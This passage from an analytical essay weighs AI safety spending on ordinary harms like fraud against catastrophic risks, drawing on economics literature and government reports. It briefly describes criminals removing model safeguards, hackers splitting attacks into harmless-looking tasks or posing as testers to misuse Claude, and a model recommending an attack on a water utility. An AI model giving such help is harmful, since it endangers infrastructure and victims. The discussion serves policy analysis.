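If the same delay applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight model would match it between about March and June 2027. AISI warns against this kind of prediction, because it made its comparison too early to show how long open-weight models would take to match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. There was some evidence in July that the jump had widened the gap. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, an overall score of 32.2 percent on hacking ability,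 against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was much better at hacking, even though the company tried to limit this by removing cyberattack material from the training data before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent. The removal doubled the failure rate but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model.

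That is what one would expect if much of a model's hacking ability comes from its general programming ability. Removing the material still has an advantage over training a model to refuse, since a user who switches off refusals would still have to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes data and skill. But the approach depends on every leading open-weight developer doing it, because criminals could use a model from any developer that doesn't.

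A model's size is another obstacle, though probably a small one. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about three trillion parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Few criminals own machines that can run such a large model, but they can rent them.

Criminals already have many weaker models to choose from. *AI Cybercrime Report Warns of Emerging AI-Powered Threats* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security vendor ThreatDown found more than 6,600 models without safeguards on Hugging Face, with about 22 million downloads in 30 days. The count doesn't show how many users were criminals or how many of the models were any good at hacking. In July 2026, ThreatDown's researchers predicted that criminal markets could offer models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. Security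 vendors gain from such warnings, but this one roughly matches AISI's estimate of the delay.

### Has criminal use changed since mid-2026?

In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform hacking within months. By September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November, the head of the NCSC warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts had still not observed a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

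Three weeks later, however, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks on organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two November statements don't have to conflict. If hackers who would have attacked anyway switch to AI tools, the number of AI-assisted attacks can rise sharply while the total hardly moves.

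In the attacks the NCSC described, none of the weaknesses was new, and the AI agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get. The agents were faster and more thorough than people, learned from failure immediately and cost little to run. In minutes, an agent can now find a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

So far, AI seems to be giving common attackers more of the abilities they already had. This fits both Manheim's warning about targets that were safe only because nobody bothered to attack them and the effect of lower costs on fraud. The evidence doesn't yet show criminals doing what GPT-6.2 Astra did to Zero Energy. The NCSC attributes the rise partly to cheap open models. If those models lag the frontier by months, criminals using them in the autumn of 2026 would not have had anything as capable as the Astra models.

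One case Underhill describes comes closer to the original argument. An attacker used mainstream models to break into several Mexican government organisations. A model detected a city water utility's control system, identified it as critical infrastructure and recommended a way to attack it. The attacker had no experience with industrial equipment and might never have considered the target otherwise. The attempt failed, so the model had broadened the attacker's aims more than their abilities.

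States and criminals are also using some of the same AI tools. The FBI has warned that both use a hacking program that was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. An investigator who finds it on a network can therefore infer less about who is responsible.

Criminals with access to a much better model may still have little use for its best abilities. Many organisations leave known flaws unpatched, and a gang that can get in through one of them has no reason to pay for research into new ones. Models often use simple methods too. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means.

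Well-defended organisations are different, because basic methods fail against them and the possible payment is large. The median ransom in Verizon's 2026 data would pay for more than 800 attempts at $168 each. A gang would have other expenses, but the cost of running the model would rarely stop it. For now, criminals' inability to get the best models without safeguards protects these organisations more than that cost does.

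### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders can use the same models, and they get them before attackers do when release is restricted. This is already affecting software maintenance. Some large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month.

However, a patch protects only the organisations that install it, and many take weeks to do so. If AI lets attackers exploit published flaws within hours, releasing many new patches could leave slow organisations worse off for a while, because each patch gives attackers a clue about the flaw it fixes.

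Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet reliable enough. An attacker whose model fails can try another company, but a defender whose model shuts down the wrong server may stop work at the company they are protecting. Manheim likewise argues that attackers will take the lead at first, even if AI eventually favours defence.

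The NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and the ministers recommended the same measures against AI attacks as against older ones. This is sound advice for the attacks of late 2026, but Zero Energy followed many best practices and two models still broke into it. If criminals get models as capable as those, these measures may no longer be enough for a company with nobody monitoring its systems. AISI has not published a comparable test with active defenders, which would show how much protection a good security team adds.

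### Novices and biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that models would meaningfully help novices, but this does not show that novices succeeded with a model where they would otherwise have failed. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, conclude that more capable AI lowers the barriers to some high-risk activities, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

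The hacking results can't show whether a model would let a novice match an expert in biology. A model can carry out a whole computer attack itself, and the tester can see whether it got in. In biology, a person still has to do the physical work, so a model could match experts on written questions and still leave a novice unable to do that work.

The delay of four to seven months doesn't apply either, because AISI says its comparison of open and closed models supports no conclusions about abilities other than hacking. But open-weight releases are permanent here too, so a developer could not take back a published model that turned out to give novices substantial help.

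Past harm has never been a good guide to this threat. There are no known cases, which is what we would expect if models gave novices no useful help, but also if they helped a good deal and very few people had tried.

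## When should more be spent on a threat that has so far done less harm?

A government should spend each additional dollar of its safety budget where it prevents the most expected harm, using past harm only as evidence of what is likely to happen and what prevention can achieve. If it instead divided the budget in proportion to past harm, it would spend nothing on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons until after the first attack.

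### The next $100 million

In this invented example, ordinary harm costs $20 billion a year, roughly what Americans reported losing to internet crime in 2025. Spending another $100 million would prevent 0.5 percent of it, saving $100 million. A catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, so its expected harm is $10 billion a year. Spending the same amount to prevent the catastrophe instead would cut that chance by a fiftieth, saving $200 million on average.

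The next $100 million should therefore go to preventing the catastrophe, even though it has never happened and its expected harm is only half that of ordinary harm. Extra money should go where it prevents the most harm. If the same $100 million could prevent 1.5 percent of ordinary harm, which is $300 million worth, it should be spent on that instead.

The answer also depends on the yearly probability of a catastrophe. At 0.05 percent the two options save the same amount, and below that the money is better spent on ordinary harm. Nobody can find out by waiting a few years whether the true probability is above or below that level. Four years will pass without a catastrophe 99.6 percent of the time if the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, and 99.96 percent of the time if it is 0.01 percent. Four years without a catastrophe would therefore barely help distinguish the two, even though the higher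 probability would justify spending on the catastrophic threat and the lower one would justify spending on ordinary harm.

The choice is rarely all or nothing, because the first money spent on a problem usually buys the most effective measures. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) cites a study of security in shopping centres. The cheapest measure, reporting suspicious packages, cut the risk by 60 percent, while searching bags at the entrances was expensive and cut it by only 15 percent. Suppose in the invented example each further $100 million saves half as much as the $100 million before it.

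| Expected saving from | Ordinary harm | Catastrophe at 0.1% a year | Catastrophe at 0.02% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | $100 million | $200 million | $40 million |
| Second $100 million | $50 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| Third $100 million | $25 million | $50 million | $10 million |

With $300 million to divide and a yearly chance of 0.1 percent, the best split is $200 million for the catastrophe and $100 million for ordinary harm. At 0.02 percent the shares swap. (A government that could spend the money on something else entirely would skip any work that saves less than it costs.)

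Splitting the money also limits the loss from misjudging the probability of catastrophe. If the true probability is 0.1 percent, the best split saves $400 million. Someone who split the money based on an estimate of 0.02 percent would still save $350 million, while someone who ignored the catastrophe would save only $175 million. People who disagree about the probability can therefore often agree to fund both.

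This assumes diminishing returns, which don't always occur. If only half the companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers, a determined buyer can go to the other half, so the last few companies to start screening may add more protection than the first few.

### Averages that depend on rare events

Real catastrophes vary in size, and the largest can account for most of the average loss even when they are very rare. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed or fat-tailed. Suppose that attacks costing $10 billion happen once in ten years, $100 billion attacks once in a century, $1 trillion attacks once in a thousand years and $10 trillion attacks once in ten thousand years. Each size costs $1 billion a year on average, so the total is $4 billion a year.

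Fifty years of records would probably show only $10 billion attacks, which would suggest a cost of about $1 billion a year. If the records included a $1 trillion attack, the estimate would be over $20 billion a year. Estimates based on past losses are therefore usually too low for a heavy-tailed threat, and occasionally much too high.

People already act on small probabilities. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) points out that the UN's climate panel calls events with a probability of up to 5 percent "extremely unlikely". That range covers most of what people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death in any given year. He attributes around half or more of the expected loss of welfare from climate change to the tail of unlikely, severe outcomes.

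A slightly fatter tail would make the invented threat much harder to assess. If each size of attack were only five times rarer than the size below it, the $10 trillion attacks would cost $8 billion a year on average, more than all the smaller ones together. Attacks ten times larger still would cost $16 billion a year. The average yearly loss would depend mainly on the largest attack the analyst was willing to consider.

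### Weitzman's theorem and Nordhaus's reply

The economist Martin Weitzman thought this problem was almost unavoidable for some catastrophes. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) starts with people who don't know how widely future outcomes vary and must estimate this from limited observations. They can learn a good deal about the middle of the range this way, but very little about the extremes. They must therefore allow for the possibility that the true range is wider than it looks, which gives their forecast a fat tail.

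Weitzman adds the common assumption that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. Worse disasters are less likely, but the value of an extra dollar to the people living through them rises faster than their probability falls. The expected value of having slightly more to consume in the future then grows without limit. He calls this result the dismal theorem.

Analysts can avoid an infinite answer by setting a limit on how bad things could get, but the answer then depends on the limit, and nobody knows which limit is right. In one of Weitzman's examples, a catastrophe with a 0.5 percent chance would leave people with a thousandth of their normal consumption. On the scale of wellbeing he uses, normal life scores −1 and the catastrophe −1,000, so the average score is about −6. Losing 83 percent of consumption for certain would give the same score, so people should be willing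 to pay up to that much to remove the risk. They should be willing to pay up to 33 percent if the catastrophe would leave them a hundredth of normal consumption, and up to 98 percent if it would leave them a ten-thousandth.

Weitzman listed pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among the handful of threats that might be comparable to climate change, though he thought climate change was worse. He did not want society to spend everything on any of them, and he admitted he didn't know how much more caution the theorem justified. He mainly objected that analysts were treating small, uncertain probabilities as zero.

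Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions, including that a total loss of consumption is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a hundred billion billion. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

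Whether a fat tail is fat enough for the theorem to apply depends on how averse people are to risk. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half were surprisingly common, at about 1 percent of the observations, but the tail was still too thin for the theorem to apply unless people are more averse to risk than economists normally find.

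These data are less reassuring about new technology because they describe disasters in single countries, which could usually still get goods and aid from the rest of the world. A record that contains no global disaster can't show how likely one is, which was Weitzman's point about limited observations.

Nordhaus's better objection is that the theorem concerns the size of the expected loss, not how much any policy could reduce it. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much a government spends on asteroid defence, however terrible they were. Likewise, the next $100 million in the invented example does good only by taking a fiftieth off the probability.

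He also suggests a way to check whether the tail matters. Planners deciding how far to build from a fault line can calculate the safe distance for earthquakes that happen at least once a century, then repeat the calculation with rarer and rarer ones. If the distance stays near 100 metres, they can stop. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the decision depends on the rarest earthquakes.

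Safety teams could do the same. Suppose the $100 million would also cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a fiftieth. If that chance is 0.001 percent a year, the expected saving grows by $20 million, which barely changes the case for spending the money. If the chance is 0.01 percent, the expected saving grows by $200 million, and the team has to consider still larger catastrophes before it can trust its answer.

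The two economists ended up closer than their mathematics suggests. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the technical details. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, agreed that tail events need careful attention and found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. If the philosopher Dethier is right that they disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities policymakers should take into account, more data would not settle the disagreement.

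### Several catastrophes at once

Even with reliable estimates for every catastrophe, a government could not judge them one at a time. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that preventing them all can be a mistake, even if preventing each one is worth more than it costs.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen, and each would halve future consumption. People would give up 40 percent of their consumption to prevent either one, and preventing each costs only 35 percent, so each looks worth preventing on its own. But once one is prevented, the future is less bleak, and people would give up only 33 percent of their remaining consumption to prevent the other. The cost is still 35 percent, so they should prevent one catastrophe and accept the other.

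Starting with the worst threat and working down the list doesn't always work, either. In another example, a society faces one large threat and two smaller ones. Its best choice is to prevent only the two smaller ones, because the large one is so expensive to prevent. But if it could prevent only one threat, it should choose the large one, and preventing all three would be better than preventing the large one alone.

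Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven real threats, using numbers they describe as very rough. The last two columns show which threats are worth preventing if people are moderately or highly averse to risk (2 or 4 on economists' usual scale).

| Threat | Average frequency | Average loss of consumption | Cost of prevention, as share of consumption | Moderate aversion | High aversion |
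|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | Once in 50 years | 17% | 2% | Prevent | Prevent |
| Climate catastrophe | Once in 250 years | 20% | 4% | Accept | Prevent |
| Nuclear terrorism | Once in 25 years | 6% | 3% | Prevent | Prevent |
| Bioterrorism | Once in 25 years | 3% | 3% | Prevent | Accept |
| Floods | Once in 6 years | 1% | 2% | Prevent | Prevent |
| Storms | Once in 7 years | 1% | 2% | Prevent | Accept |
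| Earthquakes | Once in 33 years | 1% | 1% | Accept | Accept |

The climate catastrophe and bioterrorism swap ranks because people who are very averse to risk care most about the largest losses, even if those losses are rare. A government could therefore change its priorities without learning anything new about either threat.

The usual rule, to do whatever is worth more than it costs, still works for a few projects that are small compared with the economy. An extra $100 million for a safety team is tiny by that standard, so the invented example still holds. Martin and Pindyck's result would matter much more for a measure that cost everyone a noticeable share of their income, as a long ban on advanced AI might. They also show how to treat two threats as one when the same measure prevents both, as some AI safeguards do by working against both criminals and catastrophes.

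### Irreversible harm and invisible success

Some mistakes can't be corrected later, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. A bank can refund a fraud victim and change its rules the next month, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can never take them back. Waiting for six more months of testing could be very useful if the tests might reveal a serious danger, but if the developer would learn nothing from them, the delay would only postpone the same decision.

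Caution has irreversible costs too. Weitzman noted that society may spend huge sums on alternatives to fossil fuels and later find that some were unnecessary. Ordinary harm can also be permanent, since a pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer may never earn them back.

Successful prevention can also make a threat look as if it never existed. If a model refuses to help someone make a pathogen, no one can count the people who would have died. But an agency whose work achieved nothing could also claim credit for the absence of attacks.

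Mueller and Stewart examined whether terrorism had done little harm in the United States because security measures were stopping it or because there were few terrorists. They counted 54 known cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the country in the twelve years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. These terrorists killed 19 people. Officials often told Dana Priest, a Washington Post reporter, that they had stopped other plots in secret, but they gave her no examples when she asked, even in general terms. There were few plots in the months just after September 2001, before most of the new measures took effect, which suggests that the measures were not holding back a large number of terrorists.

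AI companies could look for similar traces. Their records should show how many people asked for help with weapons, how much those people already knew and what they did after the model refused. If a company found hardly any serious attempts to get such help, it could not credit its refusals with preventing many attacks, though its records would miss people who never asked because they expected a refusal.

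### How many attacks would the money have to prevent?

Mueller and Stewart, who are critics of spending on dramatic threats, estimate that by 2010 the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic counter-terrorism than before September 2001. They couldn't say how many attacks the extra spending had prevented, so they calculated how many it would need to prevent to cover its cost. The table is based on their figures.

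| Kind of attack | Assumed loss per attack | Attacks the $75 billion a year must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing | $500 million | 150 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 15 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | One every 2.7 years |
| Nuclear bomb in a major port | $1 trillion | One every 13 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | One every 67 years |

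They concluded that the increase was probably too large, since the known plots fell far short of these numbers. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested counting each death from terrorism as two because people dread it more, but that would at most halve the numbers.

The conclusion depends heavily on the nuclear cases. If the money halves the risk, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a nuclear bomb at Grand Central would otherwise be 3 percent. Mueller and Stewart consider such an attack very unlikely. Martin and Pindyck assumed a 4 percent yearly chance of nuclear terrorism in general and mention an estimate of 7 percent. The two pairs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same budget, and past attacks could not show which pair was right.

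But a high chance of nuclear terrorism would justify only the spending that prevents it. Mueller and Stewart complain in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011) that officials dwell on a nuclear explosion in Manhattan while most of the money goes towards stopping much smaller attacks, such as bombs set off by amateurs. An AI company that cites pandemics to defend its safety budget should likewise be able to say how much of that budget makes a pandemic less likely.

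The same analysis supports some of the spending. The FBI's counter-terrorism work cost about $3 billion a year, and would be worth it if it prevented one attack like September 11 about every sixty years. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much, and Mueller and Stewart think they barely reduced the risk. Moving money from scanners to the FBI would have helped even if total counter-terrorism spending was too high.

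Counter-terrorism is also a close parallel to the complaint about AI safety. Mueller and Stewart cite a finding that by 2008 federal spending on homeland security had grown to exceed spending on all crime by $15 billion, while protection against fraud and violent crime had not increased comparably. If their estimates are roughly right, the money was misallocated, not just out of proportion to past harm.

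### The trouble with tiny probabilities

Anyone who can choose the probability can justify almost any budget. In the invented example, the work on the catastrophe covers its cost if the yearly chance is at least 0.05 percent. If someone assumes a hundred times more damage, the required chance falls to one in 200,000, and no available evidence could show that the true chance is lower. The same reasoning can support opposite policies. Mueller and Stewart quote Schneier's example of a country deciding whether to build a nuclear power plant. The plant could melt down, but without it the country could run out of power and fall into anarchy.

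The Department of Homeland Security sometimes made the problem worse by adding scores that it should have multiplied. It gave possible targets up to 80 points for their vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, so a target that no one would ever attack could still score 80 out of 100.

None of this is a reason to treat small probabilities as zero. A company can publish the probability at which its spending breaks even, so that outsiders can debate whether the real probability is higher. It should also explain how the money reduces the risk, and by how much, because the size of the reduction is often as much of a guess as the probability. Even if the hypothetical catastrophe had a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, spending $100 million to cut that chance by only a two-hundredth would save $50 million on average, and the money would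 be better spent on reducing ordinary harm.

### The claims of people already being harmed

Some people object to comparing expected harms at all, because they think someone being blackmailed today has a stronger claim to help than people who will probably never be in danger. Their objection is most convincing when a company's own product is doing the damage. A company that sells a tool for making fake sexual images has an obligation to the people in the pictures, and it can't meet that obligation by preventing a pandemic.

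However, the contrast between present and future victims is less sharp than it sounds. A catastrophe with a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 4 percent chance of happening within forty years, and many of the people it would kill are alive now. Nobody can yet identify the victims of either the catastrophe or next year's fraud. The difference is that fraud will almost certainly hurt some people, while the catastrophe may never hurt anyone.

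Dollar totals can also undercount both kinds of harm. If a safety team counted each dollar lost to ordinary harm as two, because victims suffer distress and many are poor, the two options in the first version of the example would tie. But catastrophes kill people, and Martin and Pindyck treat the death of 1 percent of the population as at least as bad as a 5 percent fall in everyone's consumption. Adjusting the total for only one kind of harm would bias the comparison toward spending on that kind.

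A reasonable compromise is to guarantee a minimum of protection against ordinary harm and divide the rest of the money according to expected harm. But this can reduce the total expected saving. With $300 million to spend and a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, reserving $200 million for ordinary harm lowers that saving from $400 million to $350 million. Many people would accept that loss, but they should know about it.

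### What can a developer do that others can't?

How the $100 million should be spent also depends on whose it is, because organisations are good at different things. Suppose a developer's next $1 million would prevent either $4 million of fraud or $8 million of expected harm from catastrophes, while a bank's would prevent either $3 million of fraud or almost no harm from catastrophes. The developer is better at both, but the bank has what economists call a comparative advantage in fraud, because it gives up almost nothing by not working on catastrophes. If the developer works on catastrophes and the bank on fraud, together they prevent $11 million of harm, compared with $7 million if both work on fraud.

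This division works only if banks try to prevent fraud. If they neglect it, cheap preventive measures will go unused, and some of them may be a better use of the developer's money than its tenth project against biological weapons.

A developer's clearest advantage is that it can test a model before release and delay the release if necessary. It also sees activity on its own servers that banks, telephone companies and police don't. A bank sees one transfer and a telephone company sees one call, but a developer may be able to see that a single account is sending declarations of love to two hundred people.

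A model's refusals prevent little harm when the criminal can easily use something else. Many models can write a scam email, so one model's refusal will rarely stop a scam. Because few models can break into a well-defended network, their developers can prevent much more harm by making them refuse, at least until someone publishes an equally capable model.

Fake sexual images fall in between. A gang that makes them for extortion can download an image model and remove its safeguards, but a schoolchild acting on impulse is less likely to do so. Blocking such images in a developer's own product would therefore probably do more against bullying than against extortion.

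## How should work on catastrophic risk relate to work on ordinary harm?

An analyst who spends a day tracing romance scammers can't spend the same day on biological weapons, so in the short run the two kinds of work compete for staff. Over several years they may help each other, because alarm about one kind of harm can bring in money for work on both. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, might not have a criminal misuse team if ministers had never worried about catastrophe.

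Many critics think talk of catastrophe mostly does damage. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes this demand. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that the debate about apocalypse ignores data centres and military AI while executives grow rich.

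Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the idea that companies invented the fear of AI catastrophe to distract people. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. That is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but such fear can still take money away from other work.

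### What headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim on the public in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing style.

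Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, or their impact, though only the third experiment asked about all three. Reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance, and its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

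The experiments give fairly convincing evidence about public concern, at least just after people have read a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about budgets. Participants could rate every danger as serious, while a manager with twenty posts to fill has to choose. The participants also had no say in how AI companies hire. To find out whether the two kinds of work compete for money, researchers would have to follow safety teams for several years and check whether fraud teams shrank, or grew more slowly, when teams working on catastrophic risk expanded.

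Campaigners on catastrophic AI risk may do better by talking about ordinary life. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on the public and concluded that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, while warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public engagement.

### Two research fields that rarely meet

Competition between the two kinds of work is better studied among researchers than among the public, because researchers choose what to work on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics, which mainly studies unfairness and other social harms. They used a language model to score how seriously each paper discussed the other field's positions and how much it combined the two fields' ideas.

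By these scores, 95.4 percent of the papers neither discussed the other field in any depth nor combined its ideas with their own. Of the remaining 163, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side without examining their disagreements, 59 examined the disagreements and tried to find common ground, and 32 attacked the other field's assumptions. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field's assumptions.

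The exact split among the 163 is uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers, their scores agreed only moderately with the model's until they read the reasons it gave and changed some of their own. But the model would have to be wrong about a great many papers to overturn the main finding. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never referred to the other field.

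The fields nevertheless work on some of the same problems, including malicious use, weak regulation and tests that don't measure what they are supposed to, but they rarely combine their technical work. None of the 59 papers that tried to build something shared by both fields dealt with making models resist attack, compared with a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field. This matters for misuse because a model that users can't trick into helping a scammer is probably also harder to trick into helping with a weapon.

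Researchers in two fields can ignore each other's work without competing for funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, though they suspect it may be one of the main causes of the hostility between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. These similar totals don't suggest that safety has displaced ethics, although ethics might have grown faster without it. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, but half of the authors with at least two papers had used both fields' vocabulary.

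Moving money from AI safety to AI ethics would not necessarily produce more work on fraud, because researchers often classify scams as misuse, which is part of safety.

### Safeguards that serve both aims

Some safeguards reduce both kinds of harm, which makes part of the argument about priorities unnecessary.

| Safeguard | Against ordinary harm | Against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of whole accounts | Can show that one user is courting two hundred strangers | Can reveal an attack that someone has split into innocent-looking tasks |
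| Misuse classifiers (programs that flag harmful requests) | Can block extortion notes and fake sexual images | Can block instructions for making a pathogen |
| Identity checks for sensitive uses | Can limit voice cloning to people who have the speaker's consent | Can limit advanced biology and hacking tools to approved users |
| Incident reporting | Warns other companies about a new scam | Warns them about a near miss |
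| Pathogen screening by DNA sellers | No use | Stops orders for dangerous sequences |
| Payment delays at banks | Give a victim time to notice the fraud | Almost no use |

Account monitoring is probably the best example of a shared safeguard, because romance scammers and the Chinese state-linked hackers who misused Claude both exploited the fact that each request could look harmless by itself. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make a similar point about chatbot advice in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. Every reply to a lonely user may be acceptable, yet months of reassurance might leave that user less willing to consider other views. They warn that finding nothing bad in a sample of a model's answers doesn't show that the model is safe for long-term use.

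Even a shared safeguard may need different settings for different harms. Suppose a company handles ten million conversations a day. Of these, 10,000 are part of a scam, and in ten a user seeks help with a weapon. The company has one classifier for scams and another for weapons. Each catches 90 percent of the conversations it is meant to catch and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest.

The scam classifier then catches 9,000 scams and flags about 10,000 honest conversations, so nearly half of its flags are right. The weapons classifier catches nine requests and also flags about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 is right. Blocking everything it flags could still be worthwhile, because a single successful attack could kill many people. The company couldn't defend blocking over a thousand honest users to stop one $500 scam, but the scam classifier would block only about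 one honest user for each scam it stops.

Incident reporting also has to work differently for rare events. Scams are common enough that reports of completed crimes show a trend within weeks. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so companies would also have to report attempts and failed safeguards. A rule that covers only incidents above a high threshold of deaths or losses would collect little useful information about either kind of harm.

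### What shared safeguards cost

Monitoring whole accounts is more intrusive than checking single messages because the company must keep conversations longer and examine more of them, including ones about illnesses, affairs and debts. If criminals steal these records, they can use them for extortion, so a safeguard can cause some of the ordinary harm it is supposed to prevent.

Identity checks carry the same danger, because stored passport scans are valuable to thieves. They also exclude people who have no documents and people who have good reasons to hide who they are, such as a dissident or a woman hiding from a violent husband. A company can reduce both problems by asking for identification only when someone wants to use a sensitive function, and by deleting the documents after checking them.

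Wrongful refusals mainly affect people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. The hackers who misused Claude said they were doing defensive security tests, which a real tester would also say. Making the model refuse more requests that include this claim hinders both hackers and testers, but a criminal can switch to an open-weight model, while a tester may be allowed to use only the model their company has approved.

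The burden can also fall unevenly on different groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech made models biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a mathematical proof that making a model both private and resistant to attack is harder than doing either alone. They want researchers to study how safeguards interfere with one another and whom this harms. A company could start by publishing how often it refuses honest requests from nurses, biology students and security testers.

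### Catastrophes first

Even when some safeguards reduce both catastrophic risk and ordinary harm, there is still money to divide between the two. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives an argument for spending it on the worst catastrophes. The careers advice organisation points out that the future could contain far more people than are alive today. Future people can't vote or buy anything, so governments and markets neglect them. An existential catastrophe would harm people alive now and could also prevent all later generations from existing.

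But this argument has no natural stopping point. If every possible future person counts fully, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs all the fraud in the world, and it is hard to imagine a finding that would justify moving money back to work on ordinary harm. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) adds that people's estimates of long-term catastrophic risks may be biased and poorly founded.

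Advice about careers also doesn't transfer easily to companies. Someone choosing a career can work on pandemics and leave fraud to the police, who will continue to investigate it. A company that sells a voice-cloning tool can't assume somebody else will stop criminals from using it.

### Resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, prefer resilience, which means strengthening society against whatever people do with AI. They expect models to keep improving quickly and very capable ones to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on making models behave well or keeping them away from criminals. They call resilience the most neglected defence and, like the Singapore Consensus, want to give it a central place.

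Kapoor and colleagues also think that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the technology will. In medicine, for example, AI may discover drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years. They ask how regulators could make testing faster. A government could treat cybersecurity the same way. If companies are slow to install patches, it could ask why and pay for whatever would speed them up.

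Resilience suits the mix of threats described so far. A hospital with working backups loses less in an attack whether the attacker is a spy or a teenager, and no matter which model they used. Resilience also protects people from models that their developers can no longer withdraw.

But the slowness that Kapoor and colleagues emphasise is a problem for their own proposal. Hospitals, banks and ministries need years to change, while a criminal can adopt a new model in an afternoon. Many organisations don't fix software flaws that attackers are known to use. If defence improves that slowly, delaying the release of a dangerous model may be the only way to give defenders time. Resilience also works best against losses that people can recover from, and is a poor substitute for preventing a pandemic that kills millions before a vaccine exists.

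### Ordinary harms that add up to a catastrophe

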